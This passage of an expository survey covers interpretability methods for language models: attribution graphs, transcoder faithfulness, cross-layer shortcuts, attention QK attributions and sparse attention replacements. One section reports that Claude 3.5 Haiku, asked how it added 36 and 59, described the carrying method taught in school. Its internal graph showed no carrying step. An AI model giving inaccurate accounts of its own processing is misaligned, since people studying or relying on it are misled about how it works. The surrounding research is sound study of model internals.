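The table entry also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal started around 1960, so the year ends in 5 for much the same reason that 36 + 59 does. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. What makes the model add in such a text remains unexplained.

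### Whether the accounts conflict

The helix and the rules can be two descriptions of the same neuron. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) − 0.9) is active when the sum ends in 5, where the cosine is 1, and off for every other last digit, where the cosine is at most 0.81. One could describe it as reading a circle with period 10 or as detecting sums that end in 5. Haiku's last-digit path corresponds roughly to that circle, and its estimate of the answer's size corresponds to the more slowly varying parts of the helix.

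Such a neuron can only read the sum if an earlier step has already written it to the stream. That step might use memorised pairs like 6 + 9, which together could build the helix for a + b without any trigonometry. Nobody has shown this within one model, but it would explain why Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix but not the calculation that produces it.

Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark believe that the models learn a real algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain their disagreement. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons with formulas based on the helix, performance was about 75% of what it was with the real inputs, so the formulas miss something. Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with certain digits, which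 don't fit the four periods well. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the algorithmic and heuristic findings with a layer-by-layer account of Llama 3 8B. The evidence so far suggests that the helix describes how these models store numbers and that the rules describe much of what their neurons do.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described a different method, saying it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, with no carrying step. Haiku was right that it uses a fact about 6 + 9, but the rest of its explanation is the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which gives it no access to the method it has learned for adding.

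### Planning a rhyme

In the poem example, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. Replacing these features at the line break with a feature for "green" changed the predicted last word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words earlier in the second line to suit "habit" instead.

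They tested this on 25 other poems by activating features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This figure covers only the last word, and the rest of the line didn't always lead up to it, as in "who tried to be helpful and green". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the features.

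In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen argue that reading a future word from a state is not enough to show planning. If a model always continues 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe may predict many of its later numbers, but the task requires no plan. They set two conditions:

- Forward planning: an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later.
- Backward planning: the same representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

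In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas". Removing that representation might stop the model from outputting "Austin" later, which would satisfy the first condition. But the representation probably doesn't influence the word "is", so the second condition would not be met.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows it, "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Features for "accountant" contributed to this choice, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models wrongly chose "a", strengthening these features fivefold made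 "an" much more likely, which suggests that these models have an incomplete version of the same mechanism.

The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through other features, such as those for choosing an article, rather than by raising the score of "an" directly.

The results on rhyming couplets were weaker than in Haiku. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger Qwen models end the second line with the new sound about 40% of the time, so they partly met the first condition. To test the second condition, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written after the change. With the new rhyme features still active, the models were about equally likely to complete either line with the new rhyme, so the earlier words in the changed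 line had done little to set it up.

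## Whether a transcoder computes the way the model does

The attribution graphs for Dallas and for 36 + 59 describe a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. Interventions on the original model confirmed some of the main steps. Researchers don't test most edges in most graphs this way, so readers have to trust that the transcoders compute their outputs in roughly the same way as the MLPs. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the transcoders' computation matches that of the MLPs.

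In August 2025, Olah said he had underestimated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models a representation, so if its features are readable and add up to the right vector, they validly describe what the vector contains, even if they are awkward for explaining the next step. A transcoder models a computation, and it can have equally readable features and make accurate predictions while using a mechanism that the MLP doesn't have. The two mechanisms may then give different results on unfamiliar inputs. Requiring the transcoder to match the model's state after every layer limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, but they can still diverge within a single layer.

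### A feature the layer does not have

Olah's example is a layer that takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Most numbers in the training data were 0, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovered the layer's neurons almost perfectly. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder then learned an extra feature that activated on p and output p. The layer has no such neuron and processes p the same way as any other input.

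The transcoder learns this feature because training rewards sparsity. To see how, take only the first three numbers, ignore negative values, and build a transcoder by hand with four features:

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds its activation to all three outputs

s₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which adds its activation to the first output only

The features s₂ and s₃ do the same as s₁ for the second and third numbers. Here is how this transcoder compares with the real layer:

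| Input | Correct output | Transcoder's output | Neurons active in the layer | Features active in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |

The transcoder handles the repeated input with one active feature instead of three. It is completely wrong about the input in the last row, but this error has little effect on training if two of these numbers are rarely nonzero together except in p. Olah's trained transcoder was less extreme, but its features for the first three numbers had also shifted to be inactive on p.

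In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strongly training rewarded sparsity. Real text also contains many repeated passages, and language models do memorise some of them. So when a graph contains a memorisation feature, it is hard to know whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

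At p, the layer and the hand-built transcoder give the same output, but they respond differently to small changes. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.99, the layer lowers only the first output. In the transcoder, only m is active, so all three outputs fall. The table of these responses is the Jacobian, with one row for each output and one column for each input:

layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

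Olah suggests adding a penalty for this difference when training the transcoder:

penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 in the example. Comparing Jacobians makes sense because, for a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum of products of the active neurons' input and output weights, so it reflects the mechanism but does not depend on irrelevant details such as the order of the neurons. Calculating it in full for a large MLP would take a lot of computation. A faster method is to pick a random direction and compare how the MLP and the transcoder respond to a small change along it. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant.

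In the toy problem, this penalty removed the memorisation feature, although the features for the three repeated numbers were still slightly off. A transcoder could also satisfy the penalty artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to a sparsity penalty that sums activations, but their steep slopes can make the Jacobian match. The tanh penalty used for CLTs discourages this because it is closer to a count of active features.

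A perfect match to the MLP's Jacobian may not be desirable if the model uses superposition. If an MLP spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, Olah expects the MLP to respond strongly to changes along one direction and weakly along nine others when that feature is active. The weak responses are side effects of sharing neurons, so a transcoder that reproduced them all would clutter the explanation with things that play no real part in the computation. The best transcoder should therefore match the Jacobian well but not perfectly, and nobody knows how close the match should be.

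### A skipped step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can go wrong in another way, because each feature can write to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph shows none of this. If the model works as the per-layer graph suggests, removing "Denmark" halfway through would weaken "Copenhagen" in later layers, and the CLT's graph would not predict this.

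With a real model, it is hard to know which graph is right. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Lange and colleagues therefore built a small network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP compares the inputs in each pair:

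u₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), u₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

u₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), u₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second MLP combines the results:

v = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − 1)

If a and b differ, one of u₁ and u₂ is 1, and if a and b are the same, u₁ and u₂ are both 0. The same goes for c and d. The four u values therefore add up to 2 only when both pairs differ, so v is 1 only then.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly, with about two active features per input, but it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected when the two values in a pair were equal and cancelled the intermediate values for that pair.

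The CLT had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. Its graph has edges from the inputs to the u values and from the inputs directly to v, but none from the u values to v. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network didn't have this problem, because their first-layer features can't write to the second MLP's output and their second-layer features read only the four u values, as the real neuron does.

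Intervening on u₁ exposes the mistake. When a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, u₁ and u₃ are both 1, so v is 1. Setting u₁ to 0 changes v to 0 in the real network, but v stays at 1 in the CLT because the first-layer features have already determined it from the inputs.

### Why extra decoders are cheap

The CLT's training objective encourages such shortcuts. A feature's sparsity penalty, tanh(c · ‖d‖ · z), depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose that c · z is 1 and that every decoder vector in use has length 1:

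| Choice | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | tanh(1) | 0.76 |
| One feature writing to four layers | tanh(√4) | 0.96 |
| Four features, each writing to one layer | 4 × tanh(1) | 3.05 |

Letting an active feature write to three more layers adds 0.20 to the sparsity penalty, while activating three more features adds 2.28. In a cross-layer transcoder that limits the number of active features directly, extra decoders can add no penalty. Training therefore favours early features that write the results of later steps, as long as the reconstruction stays accurate.

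Training can produce a lookup table even though it needs many features, because the penalty depends on how many features are active at once, and a large dictionary can hold many that are almost always off. There must still be a limit to the table's size. The toy network has only 16 inputs, and Lange and colleagues accept that real text may have too many combinations for a lookup table, in which case a CLT would have to represent the intermediate steps.

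### Signs of skipping in language models

To look for the same bias in a language model, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer and otherwise matching settings. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

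They also made graphs for a few dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, using existing transcoders. All layers contributed about equally to the model's top answer with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all contributions came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

Both results fit the theory but are weak evidence that the CLTs skip steps. CLTs are supposed to replace a chain of repeated features with one early feature, so even a perfectly faithful CLT would shift some activity towards the early layers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by blocking what one layer passes to the next for the feature in question. This should destroy the behaviour if a later layer needs the earlier result for a new step, but not if several layers merely repeat the feature.

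The most informative case is the text of the MIT License, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The graph from per-layer transcoders suggests two general mechanisms. Some features promote any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". Others respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another present-tense verb. A few direct connections from words specific to the licence may add some memorisation.

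The CLT's graph has features for saying "sell" and a feature for the commas in this list. They connect mainly to features in the first two layers. Those early features either identify single words or are active on all text. Someone reading only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence.

Lange and colleagues tested the present-tense features on other text. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing the features in the negative direction made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". The same change made it write forms like "publishing" and "printing" in a made-up licence, which it can't have memorised.

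These tests make it hard to believe that the model has only a memorised answer. They don't show how much each mechanism contributes to the real licence, because pushing the model along a direction can change its output even if that direction matters little in a normal run. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT may be right in this case and that the intermediate steps may be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders.

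They suggest several remedies. One is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers is penalised about as much as using four features. Another is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also greatly reduce the compute needed to train large CLTs. They had not tested either when they published their results. Another researcher briefly tried the separate penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers, so the shape of the penalty may not be the main cause of the imbalance.

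### Whether it matters if the outputs agree

One reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. A hand-built lookup table shows what such a test could find. Suppose the table has four features like ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each input whose answer is true, and each adds its activation to v. The table agrees with the real network on all 16 original inputs. But if a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then u₁ is 2 and the real network outputs 1, even though c and d are equal. The table outputs 0 because all four of its features are 0.

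Lange agreed that this would be an interesting test but argued that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two models could both multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input, but an explanation of how one works would be false for the other.

Another reader pointed out that a single MLP could compute the whole Boolean function, and asked whether a one-layer account would then be so bad. Lange replied that the network has two steps, so no one-step account can be faithful. On this view, a CLT is meant to teach people how the model solves the task, so perfect reconstruction is not enough. Another objection was that the licence example shows only that a CLT missed one feature. Lange answered that the theory predicts that CLTs will miss features in the middle layers.

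The first reader's standard is reasonable if the only goal is to predict outputs, but graphs are also commonly used to predict what happens when someone changes the model internally. Disabling the part that adds numbers would affect the two ways of multiplying differently. Likewise, setting u₁ to 0 reveals the skipped step even on the 16 original inputs. Anyone who wants to remove a behaviour by editing a model needs an account that correctly predicts the effects of internal changes.

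### Testing graphs by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues carried out the broadest early tests of whether graphs predict such changes. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence, summed over all its paths through the graph, predicted the size of this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

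They then measured how each removal affected later features. Across the 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures rank the feature pairs in the same order, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Few pairs had a high influence score but no measured effect, or the reverse.

This result is encouraging, but the test was lenient. It used absolute values for both the scores and the effects, so an effect in the wrong direction could still count as a success. It also froze the attention patterns, and each removal covered only the feature's own layer and the next two.

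The method also makes a direct edge nearly certain to pass. If feature A writes a vector that feature B reads, then removing that vector must reduce B's input by about the amount shown in the graph. A more meaningful test checks whether B then affects a third feature, C, as the graph predicts. A correlation that includes direct edges is therefore likely to overstate how well graphs predict longer chains.

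In a separate test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the state in the whole local replacement model and in the original model, ran both forward, and compared how the later states shifted. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was about 0.8, so even the best rescaling of one shift would leave about 36% of the other's squared length unexplained.

The agreement became much worse over further layers, especially for the size of the shifts. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is part of the reason, since the original model rescales its states after a change and the local replacement model does not. Larger CLTs were, if anything, slightly less faithful. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results. They had smaller errors one layer after the change, but in the largest versions the errors then grew slightly faster. By this test,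 the CLT's shortcuts do not make it clearly less faithful overall than per-layer transcoders.

The published case studies report many successful interventions despite these numbers, partly because they usually test something much coarser. Researchers change a whole group of features and check whether later groups and the output move in the expected direction. They usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. To change the answer, they often have to push features to negative values instead of switching them off. An experiment like this can confirm that "Texas" features promote "Austin" without showing that the graph has the right steps or strengths in between.

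### Newer tests

*DifFRACT* (2026) extended circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. It replaced 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, without error corrections, and compared the modified model's outputs with the original's on 512 prompts. The outputs could agree even if the two models computed them through different steps. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit must match the model's behaviour to follow its algorithm, but that no unified framework exists for measuring faithfulness to the algorithm.

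The Jacobian at least allows a direct comparison of a transcoder with the MLP it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B in October 2026. They measured the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, treating each as one long list of numbers:

| Features included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All transcoder features | about 0.3 |
| Only features that copy a single neuron | about 0.3 |
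| All other features | about 0.05 |

Because of superposition, even an ideal transcoder might fall well below 1, so the 0.3 is hard to judge on its own. The difference between the two groups of features is more informative. Nearly all of the agreement comes from features that copy neurons, and the researchers could have used those neurons without training a transcoder. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

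In one type of transcoder, many of the other features also stayed close to the random directions they had at the start of training. One would expect this from features that help reconstruct the MLP's output without following its steps. It also fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that, for the Sparse Transformer, a transcoder with 1% error matched the true output vectors only roughly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a further sign that a replacement with lower reconstruction error can be less faithful to the original model. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and added a trained linear correction to the output. The resulting model had a larger reconstruction error than one built from transcoders, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. The comparison favours the neurons, however, because the correction was trained partly to match those predictions directly.

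Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that the model computes across several layers would not resemble a single neuron either. Blocking what one layer passes to the next, as Lange and colleagues propose, would better distinguish the two cases.

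## Attention: why the model looks where it looks

The doubts about transcoders concern the MLPs, but attention raises a different problem. Attribution graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they show what a head copied from a position but not why it attended there.

Suppose a head gives two earlier positions scores of 3.0 and 1.0. The softmax turns these into weights:

e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88 and e¹ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.12

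Suppose also that, at full weight, the head would add 5 to a later feature's input by copying from the first position. The graph then has an edge of 5 × 0.88 = 4.4. If another feature at the first position contributes 2 of the 3 points in the score, removing it would make the two scores equal. Each weight would then be 0.5, and the edge would fall to 2.5. The edge in the graph would stay at 4.4, however, because the graph holds the weight fixed at 0.88. If this other feature only attracts attention, the graph has no edge from it to the later feature.

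Freezing the attention patterns keeps the edges linear, and Dunefsky and colleagues argued that the OV circuit is very informative by itself. This is true when the interesting part of a task is what the model copies. Ameisen and colleagues chose most of their case studies to fit this condition, and reported that on many other prompts the frozen patterns made their graphs essentially useless.

### Two prompts the graphs could not explain

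Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" at the first mention of the name act directly on the output and on features that promote "Sally" as the next word. The graph shows that the output depends on the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word instead of others in the prompt, such as "visiting" or "sad".

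Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller models. An early head marks each token with information about the token before it, so the state at "Sally" records that "Aunt" came just before. When "Aunt" appears again, a later head, called an induction head, attends to the position after the earlier "Aunt" and copies the token there. Ameisen and colleagues concede that, on this prompt, their graphs could count as a step backwards.

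The other prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, features for the letter B and for tokens that follow "(B)" strengthen the output "B". The graph doesn't show how the model picked 1945. If the model had attended to option B by chance, the graph could look much the same.

Ameisen and colleagues found three features that were active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features mattered. They guessed that the features cause a later head to attend to that option, but they could not check this using a graph with frozen attention patterns.

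### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part in July 2025. A head's score comes from the dot product of a query, Qxᵢ, and a key, Kxⱼ. If an SAE describes each state as a sum of features, one can multiply out the product:

score of j for i = sum over m and n of zₘzₙ (Qfₘ · Kfₙ) / √d + terms for biases and errors

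Here fₘ and fₙ are the directions of features active at positions i and j, respectively, and zₘ and zₙ are their activations. The bias is the constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, and the error is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum QK attributions.

With invented numbers, the score of 3.0 might come from these terms:

| Query side, at the second "Aunt" | Key side, at "Sally" | Calculation | Contribution |
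|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | "name of an aunt or uncle" | 2.0 × 3.0 × 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Bias | "a person's name" | 1.5 × 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All other terms | | | 0.3 |

Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key side would lower the score to 1.2. If the competing score stayed at 1.0, the weight on "Sally" would fall from 0.88 to 0.55.

The bias on the query side is the same at every position, so its row shows how strongly the head attends to names in general. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates a head's scores in a similar way, using the average query and the average key. One resulting term shows which tokens receive extra attention regardless of where the head attends from.

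The number of pairs could make such lists unreadable. If 100 features are active at each position, each score has 10,000 pairs. But few of them seem to matter. In an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, one pair was much stronger than all the others. An earlier project, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, kept the number of pairs small by learning a mask that discards most of them.

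### Finding the heads behind an edge

A researcher also needs to know which heads to inspect. An edge in a transcoder graph adds up the effects of all routes between two features, including chains of several heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so in each layer a route can go through one of the 12 or skip them all. Over five layers, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, even without counting the different positions a chain could pass through.

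Kamath and colleagues avoid the chains by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and measuring edges only between neighbouring layers. Information can then pass through at most one head per edge. The part of an edge that goes through attention, from feature s at position j to feature t at position i, is

attention part = sum over heads of zₛzₜ aᵢⱼ (fₜ · OVfₛ)

where aᵢⱼ is the head's attention weight and OV its OV circuit. Each term is the head loading of one head. The researcher looks for the heads with the largest loadings and then examines their QK attributions.

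This brings back the problem that transcoders had solved, because part of each edge now runs through a real MLP. Kamath and colleagues accept that these parts of the graph may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied. They had also tried two designs that keep transcoders for the MLPs and add separate features for attention, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

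An SAE also doesn't replace any part of the model. Its encoder only estimates which features are active, so these graphs don't describe a substitute network that one could run and compare with the original.

Using state readings is less of a problem for the scores themselves. A score is a product of two linear functions of the states, so the terms always add up to the true score. But they would also add up for a badly chosen set of features, so the lists still need testing by intervention.

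### What the method found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores combined a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' QK circuits, so the heads could still copy whatever they attended to. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features guide attention, because the change directly affected only the QK circuits.

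Another set of heads had linked the first "Aunt" to "Sally". In these heads, features for first names on the query side interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. The meaning of the tokens thus plays a part in where these heads attend in Haiku, whereas in the textbook account they simply attend to the previous token.

One attention score can combine several independent matches. For example, when the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Features for "Mary" matched features for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The two kinds of feature barely interacted.

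On the multiple-choice prompt, the results supported the earlier guess. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the main pair as a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key feature for a correct answer. The key feature also interacted with the query bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and, in some runs, added them to A or C. The effect on Haiku's answer supported this account.

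This explanation does not fully show how the model picked 1945, because it leaves open what activates the "correct answer" features. Those features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features at the question's mention of it. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this further because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

The analysis of antonyms was more successful. Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", and the 2025 graph showed only that features for "small" strengthen features for "large". A limited set of heads carries this edge. Weakening features for "opposite" on the heads' query side made Haiku predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which are closer in meaning to "small". Weakening features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The heads therefore appear to reverse a meaning,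 and the "opposite" features help direct them to the word to reverse.

### Comparing by attending

The most surprising case is a yes-or-no question, "The color of a banana is yellow?" Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that compare "banana" and "yellow" directly. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so if they don't. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, as one might expect.

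The comparison takes place in the QK circuit. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" has the opposite effect. To test this, the researchers weakened one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads stopped attending to "banana", the discordance heads started attending to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

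The same heads also seem to check sums. In "18+5=23?", features for numbers that are 5 apart interact with the feature for "5". Again, there was no clear sign that the model first calculated 23 and then compared it with the number given.

On this account, the model can recognize that a statement doesn't fit without first working out the right answer, so the right answer need not appear in the residual stream. The model compares two features at different positions through a dot product and adds only the result to the stream, such as a feature for "discordant statement". A researcher who listed the features before and after the layer would find "banana", "red" and "discordant statement", but not the comparison.

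### What the scores leave out

QK attributions explain a score, but the attention weight also depends on all the other scores. A score of 3.0 gives a weight of 0.88 when the only competing score is 1.0, but 0.27 when the competing score is 4.0. To explain why a head attended to one position, a researcher may have to explain why it didn't attend to another. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way of finding the ones that determined where the head attended.

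The method also largely ignores word order. In many models, a score depends on how far apart the two positions are, information that the states don't contain. If a text mentions several aunts, a name should attend to the title next to it and not to one three sentences earlier. Kamath and colleagues left this to future work.

Another difficulty is that several heads may share one job. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

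Explaining attention heads one by one could be misleading if several heads each do part of the same job. Sharing a job in this way is called attention superposition, the counterpart of superposition among neurons. *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, gives some evidence for it. They trained features that could move between positions through any mixture of a layer's heads, and compared them with features restricted to one head each. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features were harder to understand.

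Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model, which is compatible with the earlier statement. Attention superposition is plausible because a trained dictionary works better when it can mix heads, but nobody has yet shown a specific behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together.

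### Replacing the attention layer

One response is to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. Jermyn and colleagues trained a multi-token transcoder, which has an encoder at the source position and a decoder at the destination. Each feature has its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, which determines where its activation goes. They trained 100,000 features on one layer of an 18-layer model, and many had clear roles. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

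Because a multi-token transcoder reuses the original attention patterns, it can't explain them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, but they couldn't find a setup that was both accurate and sparse. However many features they used, about a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the reconstruction. They suspect that single directions are too simple to describe what determines where a head attends.

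He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the whole layer, including its QK circuits. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, has hundreds of times as many heads as the original layer. Each head reads a single direction v at the positions it attends to and writes a single direction w:

zᵢ = sum over j ≤ i of aᵢⱼ (v · xⱼ)

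output at i = sum over the K most active heads of zᵢw

Training minimises the difference between this output and the original layer's output. The main figures per layer are:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

He et al. compared Lorsa heads with SAE features in Pythia, using a language model to score how easy each was to explain. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15. About 25% of the Lorsa heads corresponded to computation spread across several of the original heads.

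In one arithmetic example, Lorsa heads follow overlapping rules similar to those other researchers found in neurons. For "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, three heads carry the first number to the last position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that activates all three.

Lorsa explains more than a multi-token transcoder because its heads have their own QK circuits. But in Llama, each circuit is shared by 128 heads because accuracy fell when He and colleagues made the circuits smaller, so it is unclear whether the heads can be understood separately. Most of the heads were also inactive, and the researchers' early attempts to find Lorsa heads that influence where later ones attend failed.

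The worry about faithfulness applies here too. Lorsa is trained only to match the original layer's outputs, and He and colleagues report that the new QK circuits are not just copies of the old ones. A Lorsa head could attend to the right position for a reason that plays no role in the original model. OpenMOSS's software guide, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, now strongly recommends starting training from the original attention weights. This may reduce the difference but doesn't rule it out.

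The same team has combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, which have sparse substitutes for both attention and MLPs. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users of the website can make graphs with these substitutes for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units appear as nodes, and selecting one lists the query and key features that contribute most to its score. Neuronpedia has also published a version of the Dallas graph with these nodes. These graphs keep the linear steps through the MLPs, which Kamath and colleagues gave up, but readers have to trust two sets of replacements instead of one.

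### Making the model itself sparser

Instead of finding a simpler description of the model, one can retrain the model to use attention more sparingly. In Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, the starting point is that softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every head reads a little from every earlier position. The researchers therefore add a gate to each connection between two positions in each head. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it opens depends on the query and the key. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss close to a target:

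| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target for the loss afterwards | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

In the sparse GPT-2, a typical head has far fewer than one open connection per token. Circuits are also smaller, since on a task that involves copying a string of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, and 9 in the sparse one.

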